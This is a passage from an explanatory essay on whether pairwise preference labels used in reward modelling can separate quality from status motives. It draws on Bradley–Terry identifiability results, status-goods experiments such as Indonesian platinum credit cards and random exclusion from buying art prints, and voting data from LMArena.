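We also can't tell from the steepness whether there is a contrast effect. A rater with a gap of 0.75 and no contrast effect would also pick the grand draft 68% of the time, and so would one with a gap of 0.5 who chooses with less random variation. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, in a model with bell-shaped noise, multiplying every score and the size of the noise by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Bradley–Terry avoids this ambiguity only because it assumes a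 fixed amount of noise.

The estimated sizes of the gaps between options depend on that assumption, because they are inferred from the noise in a rater's choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that a perfectly consistent rater would reveal only the order of her options. We can tell that one gap is wider than another only because raters are sometimes inconsistent.

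If contrast exaggerates large gaps more than small ones, the labels no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose three drafts have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and contrast increases a gap of 2 to 3 but leaves a gap of 1 unchanged. The top draft then beats the bottom one 95% of the time instead of 88%. An analyst could detect this misfit, but the ranking would still be right, and the misfit would again provide no information about status. All of this holds only when the effect depends on the gap in R alone.

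### Cycles and context effects

If a rater tends to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, giving each item a single score cannot capture her preferences. Suppose she makes each of these choices 60% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two rates imply that she would choose A over C 69% of the time, but she does so only 40% of the time.

Suppose comparisons link a finite set of answers to one prompt, and no answer always wins or always loses. Xing shows that a single Bradley–Terry score then exists if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle. In the example, they add up to about 1.2. A dataset can fail this test even when its majority preferences form a consistent order.

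Xing found such a failure in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. The cyclic part of the votes was larger than sampling noise could explain. The cause is hard to identify from votes pooled across people and prompts, because pooled votes can cycle even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three chatbots, from best to worst, A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each chatbot then beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin, even if every voter cares only about quality.

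A single rater can also produce a non-zero sum without caring about status. Suppose draft A is better than draft B, which is better than draft C. B and C follow the same outline, so the rater can easily tell that B is better, and she picks it 62% of the time. A is laid out differently, which makes it hard to compare with either, so she picks it over each of them only 52.5% of the time. She therefore picks the better draft more often than not in every pair. But if she compares each pair 1,000 times, A wins about 1,050 comparisons and B about 1,095. With equal numbers of comparisons per pair, Bradley–Terry ranks options by their total wins, so it puts B first. Xing constructs a reversal of this kind and attributes it to attention that varies from pair to pair.

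If status adds a fixed amount s to each draft's quality score v, it never creates a cycle, because v + s is itself a single score. A dataset can therefore pass Xing's test even if many of its labels reflect status preferences. Status can produce cycles only if a draft's effect on the rater's standing depends on which draft she rejects. For example, she may feel she is showing off when she chooses a grand letter over a modest one, but not when she chooses it over a pompous one.

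The last case is a context effect, where an option's value depends on what else is on offer. In pairwise data the only context is the other option, so an analyst has to infer context effects from cycles and other patterns that a single score per option can't explain. Menus of three show them more directly. If adding a third draft changes the odds between the first two, Luce's second assumption is false. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) uses such changes to recover a person's deliberate ranking when a faster, intuitive system also influences her choices. Pairs alone don't allow this, and the method assumes that the two-system model is true.

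Like a cycle, a context effect does not identify the rater's motive. A very prestigious third draft might make the grand draft look ordinary by contrast, remind the rater of what other applicants will send, or draw her attention to tone. Only the reminder involves other applicants' letters, and even then she may just want the job.

### Differences between raters

If some raters care about status more than others, an analyst might be able to use their disagreement to separate status from quality. Community Notes, which shows users' fact-checking notes beneath posts on X (formerly Twitter), similarly tries to separate a note's quality from its political appeal. The core of its algorithm models a rating as the note's quality plus the rater's ideology times the note's leaning, where negative numbers mean left and positive numbers mean right.

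*Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) shows that ratings alone cannot determine which of two notes is better. In its model, a reviewer's rating is the note's quality plus the product of the reviewer's ideology and the note's leaning. In one example, a left-leaning note has a quality of 0.8 and a leaning of −1, a right-leaning note has a quality of 0.6 and a leaning of 1, and three reviewers have ideologies of −0.5, 0 and 2. If every reviewer moves one point to the left and the qualities change to −0.2 and 1.6, all six ratings stay the same, but the right-leaning note is now better. For instance, the far-right reviewer's rating of that note changes from 0.6 + 2 to 1.6 + 1, which is still 2.6. Gamba and colleagues prove that a shift of this kind can reverse the quality ranking of any two notes with different leanings. They assume that ratings follow the model exactly,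 apart from random noise, which is the most favourable case for the algorithm.

The algorithm still has to return an answer. It penalises large estimates, and Gamba and colleagues show that this penalty moves the neutral point part of the way toward the average reviewer, so the algorithm recovers true quality only if the average reviewer is neutral. Their proof assumes no noise, one-dimensional ideology, and no correlation between a note's quality and its leaning.

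The same argument applies to status if we replace ideology with a rater's taste for prestige. Suppose Ruth and Maya, the two customers from the phone shop, compare the drafts, and Ruth picks the grand draft 38% of the time and Maya 62%. If the analyst knows that Ruth doesn't care about prestige and that the two women agree about quality, then the plain draft is better by 0.5 and prestige is worth 1.0 to Maya. But the labels would be the same if Maya cared only about quality and thought the grand draft was better by 0.5, and Ruth agreed with her about quality but would be embarrassed to send it. If prestige is what they disagree about, the analyst can infer that it is worth 1.0 more to Maya than to Ruth, but not whose weight on prestige is zero.

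Differences between raters help separate the two preferences only if the analyst knows of a rater trait that affects status preferences but not quality preferences. Age and income don't meet this condition, because older or richer raters may also differ in how they like a letter to be written.

Many datasets don't record who gave which label, which makes even the disagreement between raters ambiguous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives the example of a pair of answers that splits anonymous raters evenly. The labels would be the same if every rater chose at random, if half always preferred one answer and half the other, or if all of them saw no difference but had to pick one.

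Asking each rater to compare the same drafts twice would help show whether raters have different lasting preferences or each waver between the drafts. In the example where the grand draft wins 62% of comparisons, two different raters disagree 47% of the time. If every rater wavers with the same probabilities, a rater also contradicts herself 47% of the time. If instead 62% of raters always choose the grand draft and the rest always choose the other, no rater contradicts herself. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rates of disagreement measures how far raters' lasting preferences differ. The proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given her lasting preferences, which fails if she remembers her first answer. Repeated answers also wouldn't show whether raters choose the grand draft for its prose or for its prestige.

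### What training recovers when Bradley–Terry is false

Developers fit the Bradley–Terry model whether or not its assumptions hold. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited labels and successful training, the fitted scores come as close as any Bradley–Terry scores can to the raters' real choice probabilities. Closeness here means a low average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes generated by another. Pairs that appear more often in the data count more toward the average.

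The ranking can therefore depend on which pairs the developers collected. In the example with three drafts, removing the comparisons between B and C would rank A first again.

Pukdee and colleagues also ran a simulation with known scores. They trained one set of models on choices that obeyed Bradley–Terry and another on choices that violated it but had the same best-fitting scores. With about 131,000 comparisons, both sets of models came close to those scores. Their predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first set and 6.6 in the second. Theory implies that part of the larger error would remain with any amount of data.

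The Bradley–Terry model holds if, for a given prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one are statistically independent, so that knowing which answer won doesn't help you predict which one lost. Datasets in which someone edits a bad answer into a good one can violate this condition. Under this condition, an answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. An answer three times as common among winners as among losers scores about 1.1, whether people preferred it for its clarity or its prestige.

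Another theorem bounds the error from having a finite number of labels. It assumes that the data follow Bradley–Terry with the independence just described, that the right scores are bounded and the model can represent them, and that the comparisons connect the answers well enough. The bound on the estimate's distance from R shrinks as labels accumulate.

Economists have results that don't assume a logistic curve. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, imagine an experimenter who offers a subject randomly drawn pairs and looks for the preference that contradicts the fewest of his choices. They prove that this estimate converges on the subject's own preference if four conditions hold:

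- The set of options satisfies some mild mathematical conditions, which ordinary bundles of goods and lotteries meet.
- Wherever the subject likes x at least as much as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y between which his preference is strict. All the preferences under consideration have this property, and so does any limit of them.
- The random pairs cover the whole range of options, the draws are independent, and the chance of drawing a pair between which he is indifferent is zero.
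- He picks the option he prefers more than half the time.

If the class of possible preferences is also not too rich, in a technical sense, one can determine how fast the number of choices needed grows with the accuracy the experimenter wants.

Without the condition on limits, the estimate can be badly wrong. In *Preference Identification* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, Chambers and colleagues give the example of someone who always prefers larger numbers. After any finite number of choices, the experimenter can find a continuous preference that fits all of them but ranks 0 above 1. They also show that recovering a utility function is harder than recovering the order of the options.

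In the example, the last condition on the list rules out applying the theorem to v by treating status as a source of mistakes. The plain draft is better by v alone, but raters choose it only 38% of the time, so they make the "mistake" more often than not. The estimate would rank the grand draft higher, which is the correct order for R.

### Options that buyers never considered

A buyer who never chooses a certain car may dislike it or may never have thought of it. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* proves that demand can't distinguish these explanations, using an argument that closely resembles the one with h. For a buyer who considers only some of the cars, the proof rescales the utilities of those cars to lie between 0 and 1, keeping their order, and gives every other car a utility between −2 and −1. A buyer with these new utilities who considers every car chooses exactly as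 the original buyer did. The proof assumes that each option's utility is continuous and rises with the money the buyer has left, that the set of cars she considers doesn't change with prices, and that ties have zero probability.

The equivalence can fail if everyone who considers a car would take it for a large enough subsidy. In that case, if an enormous subsidy still persuades only 70% of buyers, the other 30% can't have considered it. Allen (2024), in *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility*, studies a related model. In it, utility is the sum of a known part, such as a negative price, and an unknown part that varies between people, and consideration doesn't respond to the known part. He finds that limited and full consideration are indistinguishable whenever differences in the known part are bounded. Even a very wide range of prices can't distinguish them, because a buyer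 who dislikes a car intensely makes the same choices as one who has never heard of it.

In Allen's model too, an analyst can work out the welfare effects of a price change without knowing which options each person considered. But Allen also examines a policy that makes everyone consider a particular option. This policy has no effect if people already consider everything, but if they don't, the same choice data are compatible with any gain from zero upward, since people who overlooked the option might have valued it enormously.

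With R, an analyst can predict what similar raters will pick under the same conditions without knowing v or s. But pairwise labels don't determine what raters would pick if they stopped caring about their standing. The grand draft's share would fall from 62% to 38% on one account and stay at 62% on the other, and by choosing h an analyst could make the same labels fit any share between 0 and 100%.

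## What extra information separates quality from status, and what have experiments found?

Suppose a careers course asks students to choose between two cover letters, one formal and one friendly. Half the students, picked at random, know that the class will see their choice, and the other half choose in private. The formal letter wins 60% of the public comparisons and 45% of the private ones.

Labels from a single situation fit any split between quality and status, so either result on its own does too. We can learn more by comparing the two results. If an audience changes only what a choice does for a student's standing, then the difference between the two groups is due to status. This assumption is an exclusion restriction, like the assumption that the café's move changed only the neighbour's walk.

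Let v be the formal letter's lead in quality, and s its lead in status when the class is watching. Under Bradley–Terry,

in public: v + s = ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41

in private: v = ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20

so s is about 0.61. The students slightly prefer the friendly letter for itself, but the formal one does enough for their standing to win in front of the class.

We subtract log-odds rather than percentages because the same change in score moves a percentage by different amounts depending on where it starts. If a letter already wins 90% of private comparisons, adding 0.61 to its log-odds raises that to only 94%. In percentage points, status would seem to have a much weaker effect on that letter than on the formal one, even though it adds the same amount to both scores.

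Estimating s precisely also takes a fair number of students. A 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 0.05 to 1.17 with 100 students in each group, and from about 0.43 to 0.78 with 1,000 in each.

### What the subtraction assumes

Making choices public isolates status only if the audience gives students no information about quality and introduces no other social motives. If students in the public group can see what their classmates have already picked, some may choose the formal letter because they trust their classmates' judgment, and part of the 0.61 would then reflect learning about quality. Students may also choose it to please a teacher who likes formal letters.

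Choices must be equally noisy in both groups, but people may take more care when others are watching. If that extra care doubles every gap in public, then 2(v + s) is 0.41, and s is 0.40 instead of 0.61.

If all the students had the same scores, extra care alone could never take the formal letter from below 50% to above it, because magnifying a negative gap leaves it negative. But students in a real class differ, and then extra care alone can produce exactly the results we started with. Suppose nobody cares about status, 60% of the students prefer the formal letter by a gap of 0.3, and 40% prefer the friendly one by a gap of 1. With the usual amount of noise, the formal letter wins 45% of comparisons. If students chose without any noise when their classmates were watching, each would pick their favourite, and the formal letter would win 60%.

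As a check, the experimenter could include a pair of letters that differ only in something with no bearing on status. If the better letter wins equally often in public and in private, the noise is probably similar. It would also help to have each student choose many times in both conditions, because the experimenter could then subtract each student's own log-odds.

Finally, the subtraction assumes that status doesn't affect private choices. But a student may like to think of herself as someone who writes formal letters, even when nobody else will know. If that adds 0.3 to the formal letter's score in both groups, its lead in quality is really −0.50, and status contributes 0.91 in public. The subtraction misses this 0.3 because it finds only the part of status that depends on the audience.

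### Purple credit cards

*Status Goods* (Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment of this type with a large bank in Indonesia. The bank issued classic, gold and platinum credit cards. The platinum card was dark purple with the word "Platinum" across the front, and new customers normally needed an income of at least 500 million rupiah (about $35,500) to get one. Only 10% of the bank's active card customers qualified.

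The bank phoned holders of gold cards and offered them the platinum card's credit limit and services for an extra 360,000 rupiah (about $26) a year. It offered one randomly chosen group the upgrade on a platinum card, and another group the same benefits on a new gold card that looked just like their old one. The callers told both groups that they had been picked at random, so that customers wouldn't take the offer as a sign of their place in the income distribution.

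Of the 281 customers offered the platinum card, 21.0% accepted, compared with 13.7% of the 271 offered the same benefits on a gold card. The difference is about 0.52 in log-odds (95% interval roughly 0.07 to 0.97). Another 283 customers were told that the bank had chosen them for a platinum card because they were among its top customers, and 23.0% accepted, which is not significantly different from 21.0%.

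To put a price on the card's status, the bank called back some of the customers who had turned down the benefits on a gold card and offered them a 25% discount. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that this discount would have raised acceptance by 3.7 percentage points, about half the effect of the platinum card. They infer that the average customer valued the status at about $15.50 a year, but treat the figure as suggestive because the bank didn't randomise the discount.

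The experiment relies on customers believing that the benefits were identical. In a follow-up survey of people who had declined the gold-card version, only 1% said they doubted this, and none said they were offended at not being offered the platinum card, though people may not admit to taking offence. The sales pitches also differed. Callers described the platinum card as elegantly designed and said that everybody would notice it. Some customers may simply have liked its design better, and Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment can't fully rule that out.

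The next experiment tested whether customers would pay for a card that people with lower incomes couldn't get. The bank had recently lowered the income requirement for a platinum card to 300 million rupiah. Callers asked existing platinum customers with incomes above the old requirement whether they would pay slightly more for a new "diamond" card with the same benefits but a different colour. Of the 51 customers who heard only this, 21.6% said yes. Another 42 customers were also told that people with lower incomes could now get a platinum card but not a diamond one, and 40.5% of them said yes.

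This resembles the case in which the phone shop opens its better phone to everyone and Maya values hers less. The platinum card's benefits hadn't changed, but more people could have it. The result is direct, though not strong, evidence of a positional externality. With only 93 customers, a difference this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if the news had no effect. Callers also strongly suggested to customers that their cards were worth less by saying that banks now gave platinum cards to "nearly anyone". The diamond card didn't exist yet, although everyone who said yes agreed to pay about $1 to receive a formal offer.

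How people used their cards suggests that being seen with them mattered. Among customers with nearly the same credit limit, those with platinum cards made about 18% of their transactions in restaurants, bars and other places where companions could see the card, compared with 11% for those with gold cards. Online purchases, which nobody sees, made up about the same share for both groups. A survey found no significant difference in how often the two groups ate out, so platinum customers seem to have used the card for meals they would otherwise have paid for another way. Nearly half of the platinum customers owned another card that offered cash back. But the bank didn't assign these cards at random, and people who like to show off may have been more likely to get a platinum card.

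### Truffles, seen and unseen

Making a purchase public can affect people in ways that have little to do with status, such as making them feel watched or worry about looking greedy. In *Status and the Demand for Visible Goods*, Clingingsmith and Sheremeta (2018) let participants spend income on chocolate truffles. To account for these other effects, they varied both whether the purchase was visible to others and whether the income was linked to social status or assigned at random.

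Visibility greatly increased demand when income was linked to status, but not when income was random and buying a lot of truffles showed only that the buyer was lucky. If embarrassment or a general wish to be noticed had caused the increase, it should have appeared in both cases.

The same idea would improve the careers course. Suppose that making choices public adds 0.61 to the formal letter's log-odds in an ordinary class, but only 0.20 in a class where everyone knows that the students are picking for somebody else, so the choice doesn't reflect on them. The difference, 0.41, is a better estimate of status. It still assumes that the audience's other effects are equally strong in both classes.

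### Excluding people at random

In Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, the buyer doesn't need an audience. She enjoys having something that another person wants more than she does and cannot get. If her own taste for an object is worth v to her, and the excluded person who wants it most would value it at w, then its total value to her is

v + α·(w − v)

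whenever w is larger than v, and just v otherwise. The number α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, measures how much she cares about other people's unmet desire. If she values an art print at $4, an excluded person values it at $10, and α is 0.5, she will pay up to $7.

Their first experiment tested this with 118 people, who came to a laboratory in groups of four, six or eight and could buy a T-shirt made specially for the lab's experiments. Each person wrote down the most they would pay. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and everyone who had offered more bought a shirt at that price. This procedure gives people a reason to answer honestly, because their offer affects whether they buy but not what they pay.

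In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one, two or three people from buying the shirt. The median offer among the others was $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions where everybody could buy. The average offer rose by about $1.69, a smaller proportional increase. The shirt was the same in both kinds of session, and the die roll gave no information about its quality.

But people could see who had been barred, so the buyers may have been thinking about how they looked to the others. They might also have felt lucky that the die roll hadn't barred them. So Imas and Madarász ran two more experiments online, where participants never met, using prints of a painting by one of the two economists.

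In the larger of these, with 446 people, each participant was grouped with three strangers and stated what she would pay if one, two or all three of them had to win a coin toss to be allowed to buy. Among participants who knew that the strangers wanted the print at least as much as they did, the average offer was $3.67 when one stranger faced a coin toss, and it rose by 32 cents with two tosses and 68 cents with three. Offers did not change significantly among participants who knew that the strangers wanted the print no more than they did.

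That comparison addresses several alternative explanations. If participants had thought that exclusion made the print rarer or better, or had assumed that the experimenters wanted higher offers with more coins, their offers should have risen regardless of what the strangers wanted. Knowing that others loved the print could have raised participants' opinion of it, but they knew that before any coin toss, so it can't explain why three coins raised their offers more than one did.

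In the other online experiment, 100 people named a price for the print in two situations. The median was $4 when everyone could buy it and $6 when only a random 60 of the 100 could.

In *What will be scarce?*, an essay on work after automation, Imas writes that willingness to pay roughly doubled when others were excluded and that the participants were anonymous. The published increases were smaller in the experiments without an audience. Median willingness to pay doubled in the laboratory, where people sat in the same room, but rose by half in the anonymous experiment with 100 people.

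### What remains without an audience

Even the smaller effect matters for the careers course. Having students choose in private removes the wish to signal to others, but it doesn't remove every positional preference. A student might still enjoy having a letter that other people want and can't get. The private comparisons would include that enjoyment, and the subtraction would count it as quality.

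By the definition used here, the effect is a status preference if the buyer enjoys feeling superior to the people who missed out, because that feeling concerns her standing in her own eyes. Imas and Madarász call the motive "superiority-seeking", but their participants only named prices and could have offered the extra 68 cents without feeling superior.

The effect also doesn't fit the usual comparison term, which depends on the average amount others own. In another laboratory experiment with 274 people, Imas and Madarász auctioned a single T-shirt to the highest bidder. Only one person could get the shirt, whether or not anyone was barred from bidding, so the winner could always expect everyone else to own none. Barring people at random still raised the average bid by 78 cents, in an experiment where bids averaged $1.41. Barring two people from a group of six raised bids by about twice as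 much as adding two bidders to a group of four.

In an ordinary auction, the winner is usually the person who wants the shirt most, so nobody who wanted it more goes without it. When experimenters exclude some bidders by rolling a die, one of those excluded may have wanted it more than the winner. When they instead barred the people who had said they wanted it least, bids mostly stayed closer to those in an ordinary auction than under random exclusion. But the difference between the two ways of excluding people was statistically clear only when two people were barred, not one or three.

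Imas and Madarász argue that their theory could also explain the credit card results. In their account, when people with lower incomes become eligible for a platinum card, fewer of them want the card but can't have it, so owning one becomes less enjoyable, even if it stays in a drawer. The diamond card result fits this account as well as it fits signalling. The restaurant data favour signalling, because other people's unmet desire gives a customer no reason to prefer using the card at dinner to using it online. But selection could also explain the restaurant data, so the credit card evidence doesn't show which motive was stronger.

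Bursztyn and colleagues found some evidence that people also seek status for their own sense of worth. They asked 405 people online to write about either an event that had made them proud or the last film they had seen. They then measured how much more each person would pay for a gift certificate for luxury clothes than for one for ordinary clothes. This premium was smaller among those who had written about feeling proud. Nobody else learned anything about the participants from the writing exercise, so an audience can't have caused the difference, though people who feel proud might need an audience's approval less. A similar test with the bank's customers was too small to give a precise answer.

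The effect also varied a great deal between people. Among online participants who knew that the strangers wanted the print, 51% offered more when three strangers faced a coin toss than when only one did, 29% offered the same, and 20% offered less. (These shares leave out people whose first offer was already at the minimum or maximum.) Those who offered less may have felt sorry for the strangers or answered inconsistently. The average effect of 68 cents describes few participants well, since those who offered more raised their offers by $2.44 on average.

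### Art made by people and by AI

In his essay, Imas also describes an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for physical art prints. The descriptions varied in how much AI was used to make the print and whether there would be one copy or many. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but an AI-generated print by only 21%.

If bidders valued each print at $10 when many copies existed, they would value the only copy at $14.40 (44% more) if a person had made it and $12.10 (21% more) if AI had. Because each percentage compares prints of the same kind, a general dislike of AI art would not by itself produce the gap, provided it lowered the AI print's price by the same proportion whether there was one copy or many.

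Imas argues that bidders regard anything made by AI as reproducible, whatever the seller promises about the number of copies. If so, they may value exclusivity equally for human and AI work but doubt it more for AI work. Suppose that being certain of owning the only copy is worth 44%, whoever made the print. If bidders fully believed the claim for human work but gave it about a 48% chance of being true for AI work, exclusivity would appear to be worth 44% for human work and 21% for AI work. Asking bidders how many copies they expected to exist in ten years would help show whether they value exclusivity less for AI work or only doubt it more.

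The number of copies is also a weaker test of status than a coin toss, because a buyer might expect to resell a unique print for more, or assume that an artist makes only one copy of her best work. Imas reports the two percentages without the number of bidders or a margin of error, and no journal article on the experiment seems to have appeared, so the results are best treated as preliminary.

A label such as "made by AI" would not separate status from quality, because it also changes how people judge quality, even though the picture stays the same. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which experimenters told people that AI had made a painting. People then liked it less and rated it as less beautiful, less profound and worth less. Ratings fell even among participants who said they couldn't tell human and AI works apart, and when people rated the same image again after learning where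 it came from.

The usual explanations for preferring art labelled as human-made are that people value the effort behind a work, its connection to its maker, and the experience they attribute to a human mind. Wanting a painting because someone laboured over it is an intrinsic quality preference by the definitions used here, because the painting's history doesn't depend on what other people own. The label affects this source of preference as well as any prestige that human-made art carries, so a study of this sort can measure the label's effect but not how much of it is due to status.

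### Choosing between worlds

In a hypothetical survey question, people can choose what everybody else has as well as what they have themselves, which they can't do when shopping. Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, asked 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices would be the same in both worlds. About half chose the lower income.

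With the linear comparison term used for the phones, a person values the lower income at (a + b)·50 − b·25 and the higher income at (a + b)·100 − b·200, with incomes in thousands of dollars. She chooses the lower one only if b is more than two-sevenths of a + b, which means that more than about 29% of the benefit she gets from an extra dollar comes from moving up relative to others. We couldn't learn this from the phone shop's records, because r cancelled whenever customers compared two phones. Here the average differs between the options, so it doesn't cancel.

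A single answer gives only a bound, but further questions can narrow the range. If the same person would refuse to drop to $40,000 in the world where others earn $25,000, then 175b is less than 60(a + b), so her share b/(a + b) is below 60/175, or about 34%.

Answers also depended on what was being compared. Solnick and Hemenway's respondents cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about it in vacation time. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, found that relative consumption mattered more for cars and housing than for vacations and insurance, but still mattered for both of the latter. People also cared about how good their cars and houses were in absolute terms.

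These choices have no real consequences for respondents, and imagining a different world is hard. Someone may pick the lower income because it is twice the average and she expects it to get her the better house or school, even if she has been told that prices are the same. That would be a positional preference, but not necessarily a wish for status.

### Goods that people value for their price

Prices alone can sometimes provide the extra information. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng used the term "diamond goods" in 1987 for things that people value for what they cost. If a buyer cares only about how much she spends on diamonds, she buys half as many when the price doubles and is just as happy as before.

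An ordinary buyer whose utility from diamonds is the logarithm of their quantity, q, also halves her purchase when the price, p, doubles. If a buyer's utility is instead the logarithm of spending, ln(p·q), it equals ln p + ln q. She can't change p, so the price term cancels from her choice, just as the reference level did. The price rise does, however, leave the ordinary buyer worse off.

*Revealed Preferences for Diamond Goods* (Cosaert, 2018) instead develops tests for consistency across many purchases. Suppose jewels cost $10 each one year, and a woman with $1,000 buys 20 jewels and $800 worth of plain clothes. The next year jewels cost $20, and with $1,200 she buys 25 jewels and $700 worth of clothes. She could have afforded the second combination in the first year, with $50 to spare, and the first combination in the second year. Her choices are therefore inconsistent if she values jewels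 by their number, but not if she values them by their cost, because $500 worth of jewels and $700 worth of clothes was beyond her budget in the first year.

Such a pattern would be evidence against a fixed taste for the jewels themselves. But her tastes may have changed between the two years, or she may have taken the higher price as a sign of better jewels.

### Frames and peers

The careers course treats private choices as the ones that reveal quality. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study what we can learn without favouring either condition. They define a frame as a feature of the situation that affects choices but not how good the options are for the chooser.

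Suppose each student has a definite choice in each condition, and an audience never makes anyone switch from the formal letter to the friendly one. Then 45% would choose the formal letter either way, 40% would choose the friendly letter either way, and the other 15% would choose the friendly letter in private and the formal letter with an audience. Among the students whose choice doesn't depend on the audience, 45 out of 85, or 53%, prefer the formal letter. In private, though, 55% of all students choose the friendly letter. That figure includes the 15% who are swayed, so using it to measure real preferences assumes that their private choice is the real one. Whether that assumption is right depends on why the audience sways them, which we can't tell from the choices.

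Other models use the choices of peers. In *Behavioral Influence* (2023), Chambers, Cuhadaroglu and Masatlioglu assume that a person's choices depend partly on her own evaluation of the options and partly on what she sees another person choose. Suppose a student picks the formal letter 45% of the time when her friend picks it 50% of the time, and 60% of the time when her friend picks it 80% of the time. If the effect is linear, each extra percentage point in the friend's rate adds half a point to hers. Her own evaluation and her friend's example then have equal weight, and based on her own evaluation alone she would pick the formal letter 40% of the time.

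This works only if something other than the student's taste changes what her friend does. Friends often like the same things, and a teacher may persuade both of them at once, so their choices can match even if neither influences the other. Even if an experimenter controls the friend's choices, the student may follow them because she wants to fit in or because she thinks her friend is a good judge of letters. The model measures both kinds of influence together, so separating status from learning requires another condition, such as telling the student that her friend chose by tossing a coin.

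### Where the evidence conflicts

Clingingsmith and Sheremeta changed what a purchase could reveal about the buyer, and found that visibility raised demand for truffles only when income was linked to status. In Imas and Madarász's experiment, which changed who else could buy, anonymous buyers paid more for an art print when others might miss out. These findings seem to differ on whether people need an audience, but both can be true because the experiments changed different things. An experiment that varied both would show whether the effects add up or whether one replaces the other.

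There is a similar conflict over which goods are positional. The survey by Alpizar and colleagues suggests that people care whether their insurance is better than other people's, which they should hardly do if status came only from what others can see. The anonymous experiments make this result more believable because they show that comparisons can affect what people pay for something nobody will see them buy. But a question that mentions other people's insurance draws attention to it, and people may rarely think about it otherwise.

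A label can also change how people rate a work without much changing what they will pay for it. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by either a human or AI. People rated the story lower when the label said AI, but the label made little difference to how long they spent reading it or how much they were willing to pay and work to finish it. Whether an experiment finds that the label matters can therefore depend on whether it measures ratings or payments.

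## Do people's comparisons of AI answers carry status preferences?

Experimenters have found signs of status preferences in people's choices of credit cards and chocolate truffles, but they weren't studying comparisons of AI answers. Whether status affects those comparisons depends partly on what the raters know and who will see the answers they pick, both of which vary with how the data are collected.

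On LMArena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user types a request and gets answers from two randomly chosen AI models whose names are hidden. She can vote for either answer, call it a tie or say both are bad. The site then reveals the names and uses her vote to update a public ranking. It had collected more than 4.2 million such votes by October 2025, according to *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025).

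AI companies also pay annotators to compare answers under written guidelines. Caoui lists these guidelines among the ways companies shape how their models write, for example by favouring a formal or conversational tone. Annotators often judge answers to requests that other people wrote, and they have no use for the answers.

Finally, people compare AI models when they decide which one to use or pay for. They usually know who made each model and may have heard friends or colleagues praise it.

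| Way status could enter | Blind votes | Paid annotation | Choices with the brand known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige of the brand | Closed, unless the voter recognises the model | Closed if the company hides the names | Open |
| Prestige cues in the text | Open | Open, unless the guidelines rule them out | Open |
| Flattery of the rater | Open | Mostly closed if someone else wrote the request | Open |
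| An imagined audience | Open if the voter may show the answer to someone | Mostly limited to people who check the annotator's work | Open |
| Use of the answer in a contest | Open if the voter needs it for one | Closed | Open |

The contest row covers cases like the job applicant's, where a preference is positional but need not be about status.

Even when names are hidden, formatting can reveal which model wrote an answer. According to Caoui, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini put tables in roughly 30–40% of their answers, while Anthropic's models rarely used them. A regular visitor could sometimes guess the company and vote for its model because she wanted that company to top the ranking.

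Paid annotation leaves fewer ways for status preferences to enter the data, but an annotator who wants to keep her job may pick the answer she thinks the company would prefer. Her labels then reflect the guidelines more than her own taste. If the people who wrote the guidelines like a distinguished tone, prestige can still affect the labels.

People seem to care who reads their conversations. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical subscriptions. The feature they valued most was a guarantee that no human would review their conversations, which Zou estimates was worth $11.20 a month. They may have been afraid of looking foolish, but they may also have worried about leaks.

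### What wins votes on LMArena

Caoui's demand model is similar to Bradley–Terry but divides each answer's score into three parts. The first depends on measurable features of style, such as length, formatting, readability and tone. The second is the average quality of the AI model that wrote the answer, and the third is random. The weight on each feature can vary with the request and the voter. If both scores fall below a threshold, the voter says both answers are bad.

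Caoui fitted this model to 85,257 votes from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI models with high average quality tended to do well on standard tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The estimates imply that if two answers have the same style, but one comes from an AI model that scores 10 points higher on a 100-point index of these tests, that answer wins about 58% of the time.

Caoui's abstract also links perceived quality to reasoning ability and to the size of the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. But in the detailed results, when test scores are held fixed, the context window has almost no effect, and models that reason before answering do worse, which Caoui attributes to their slower responses.

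The link between votes and test scores is good evidence that votes partly reflect quality. Voters see neither the scores nor the models' names, so they can't be impressed by a high score. But models that do well on tests may also write answers that sound more expert, and Caoui's measures of style would capture only part of this. The rest would count toward the model's average quality.

Length and tone also matter. With an average voter, an answer one standard deviation (about 1,200 tokens, or word fragments) longer than an otherwise identical rival would win about 67% of the time. Caoui warns that this isn't purely a taste for length, because longer answers also tend to be more complete. A tentative answer would win about 45% of the time against an otherwise identical answer in a neutral tone, and a negative one would win about 42%.

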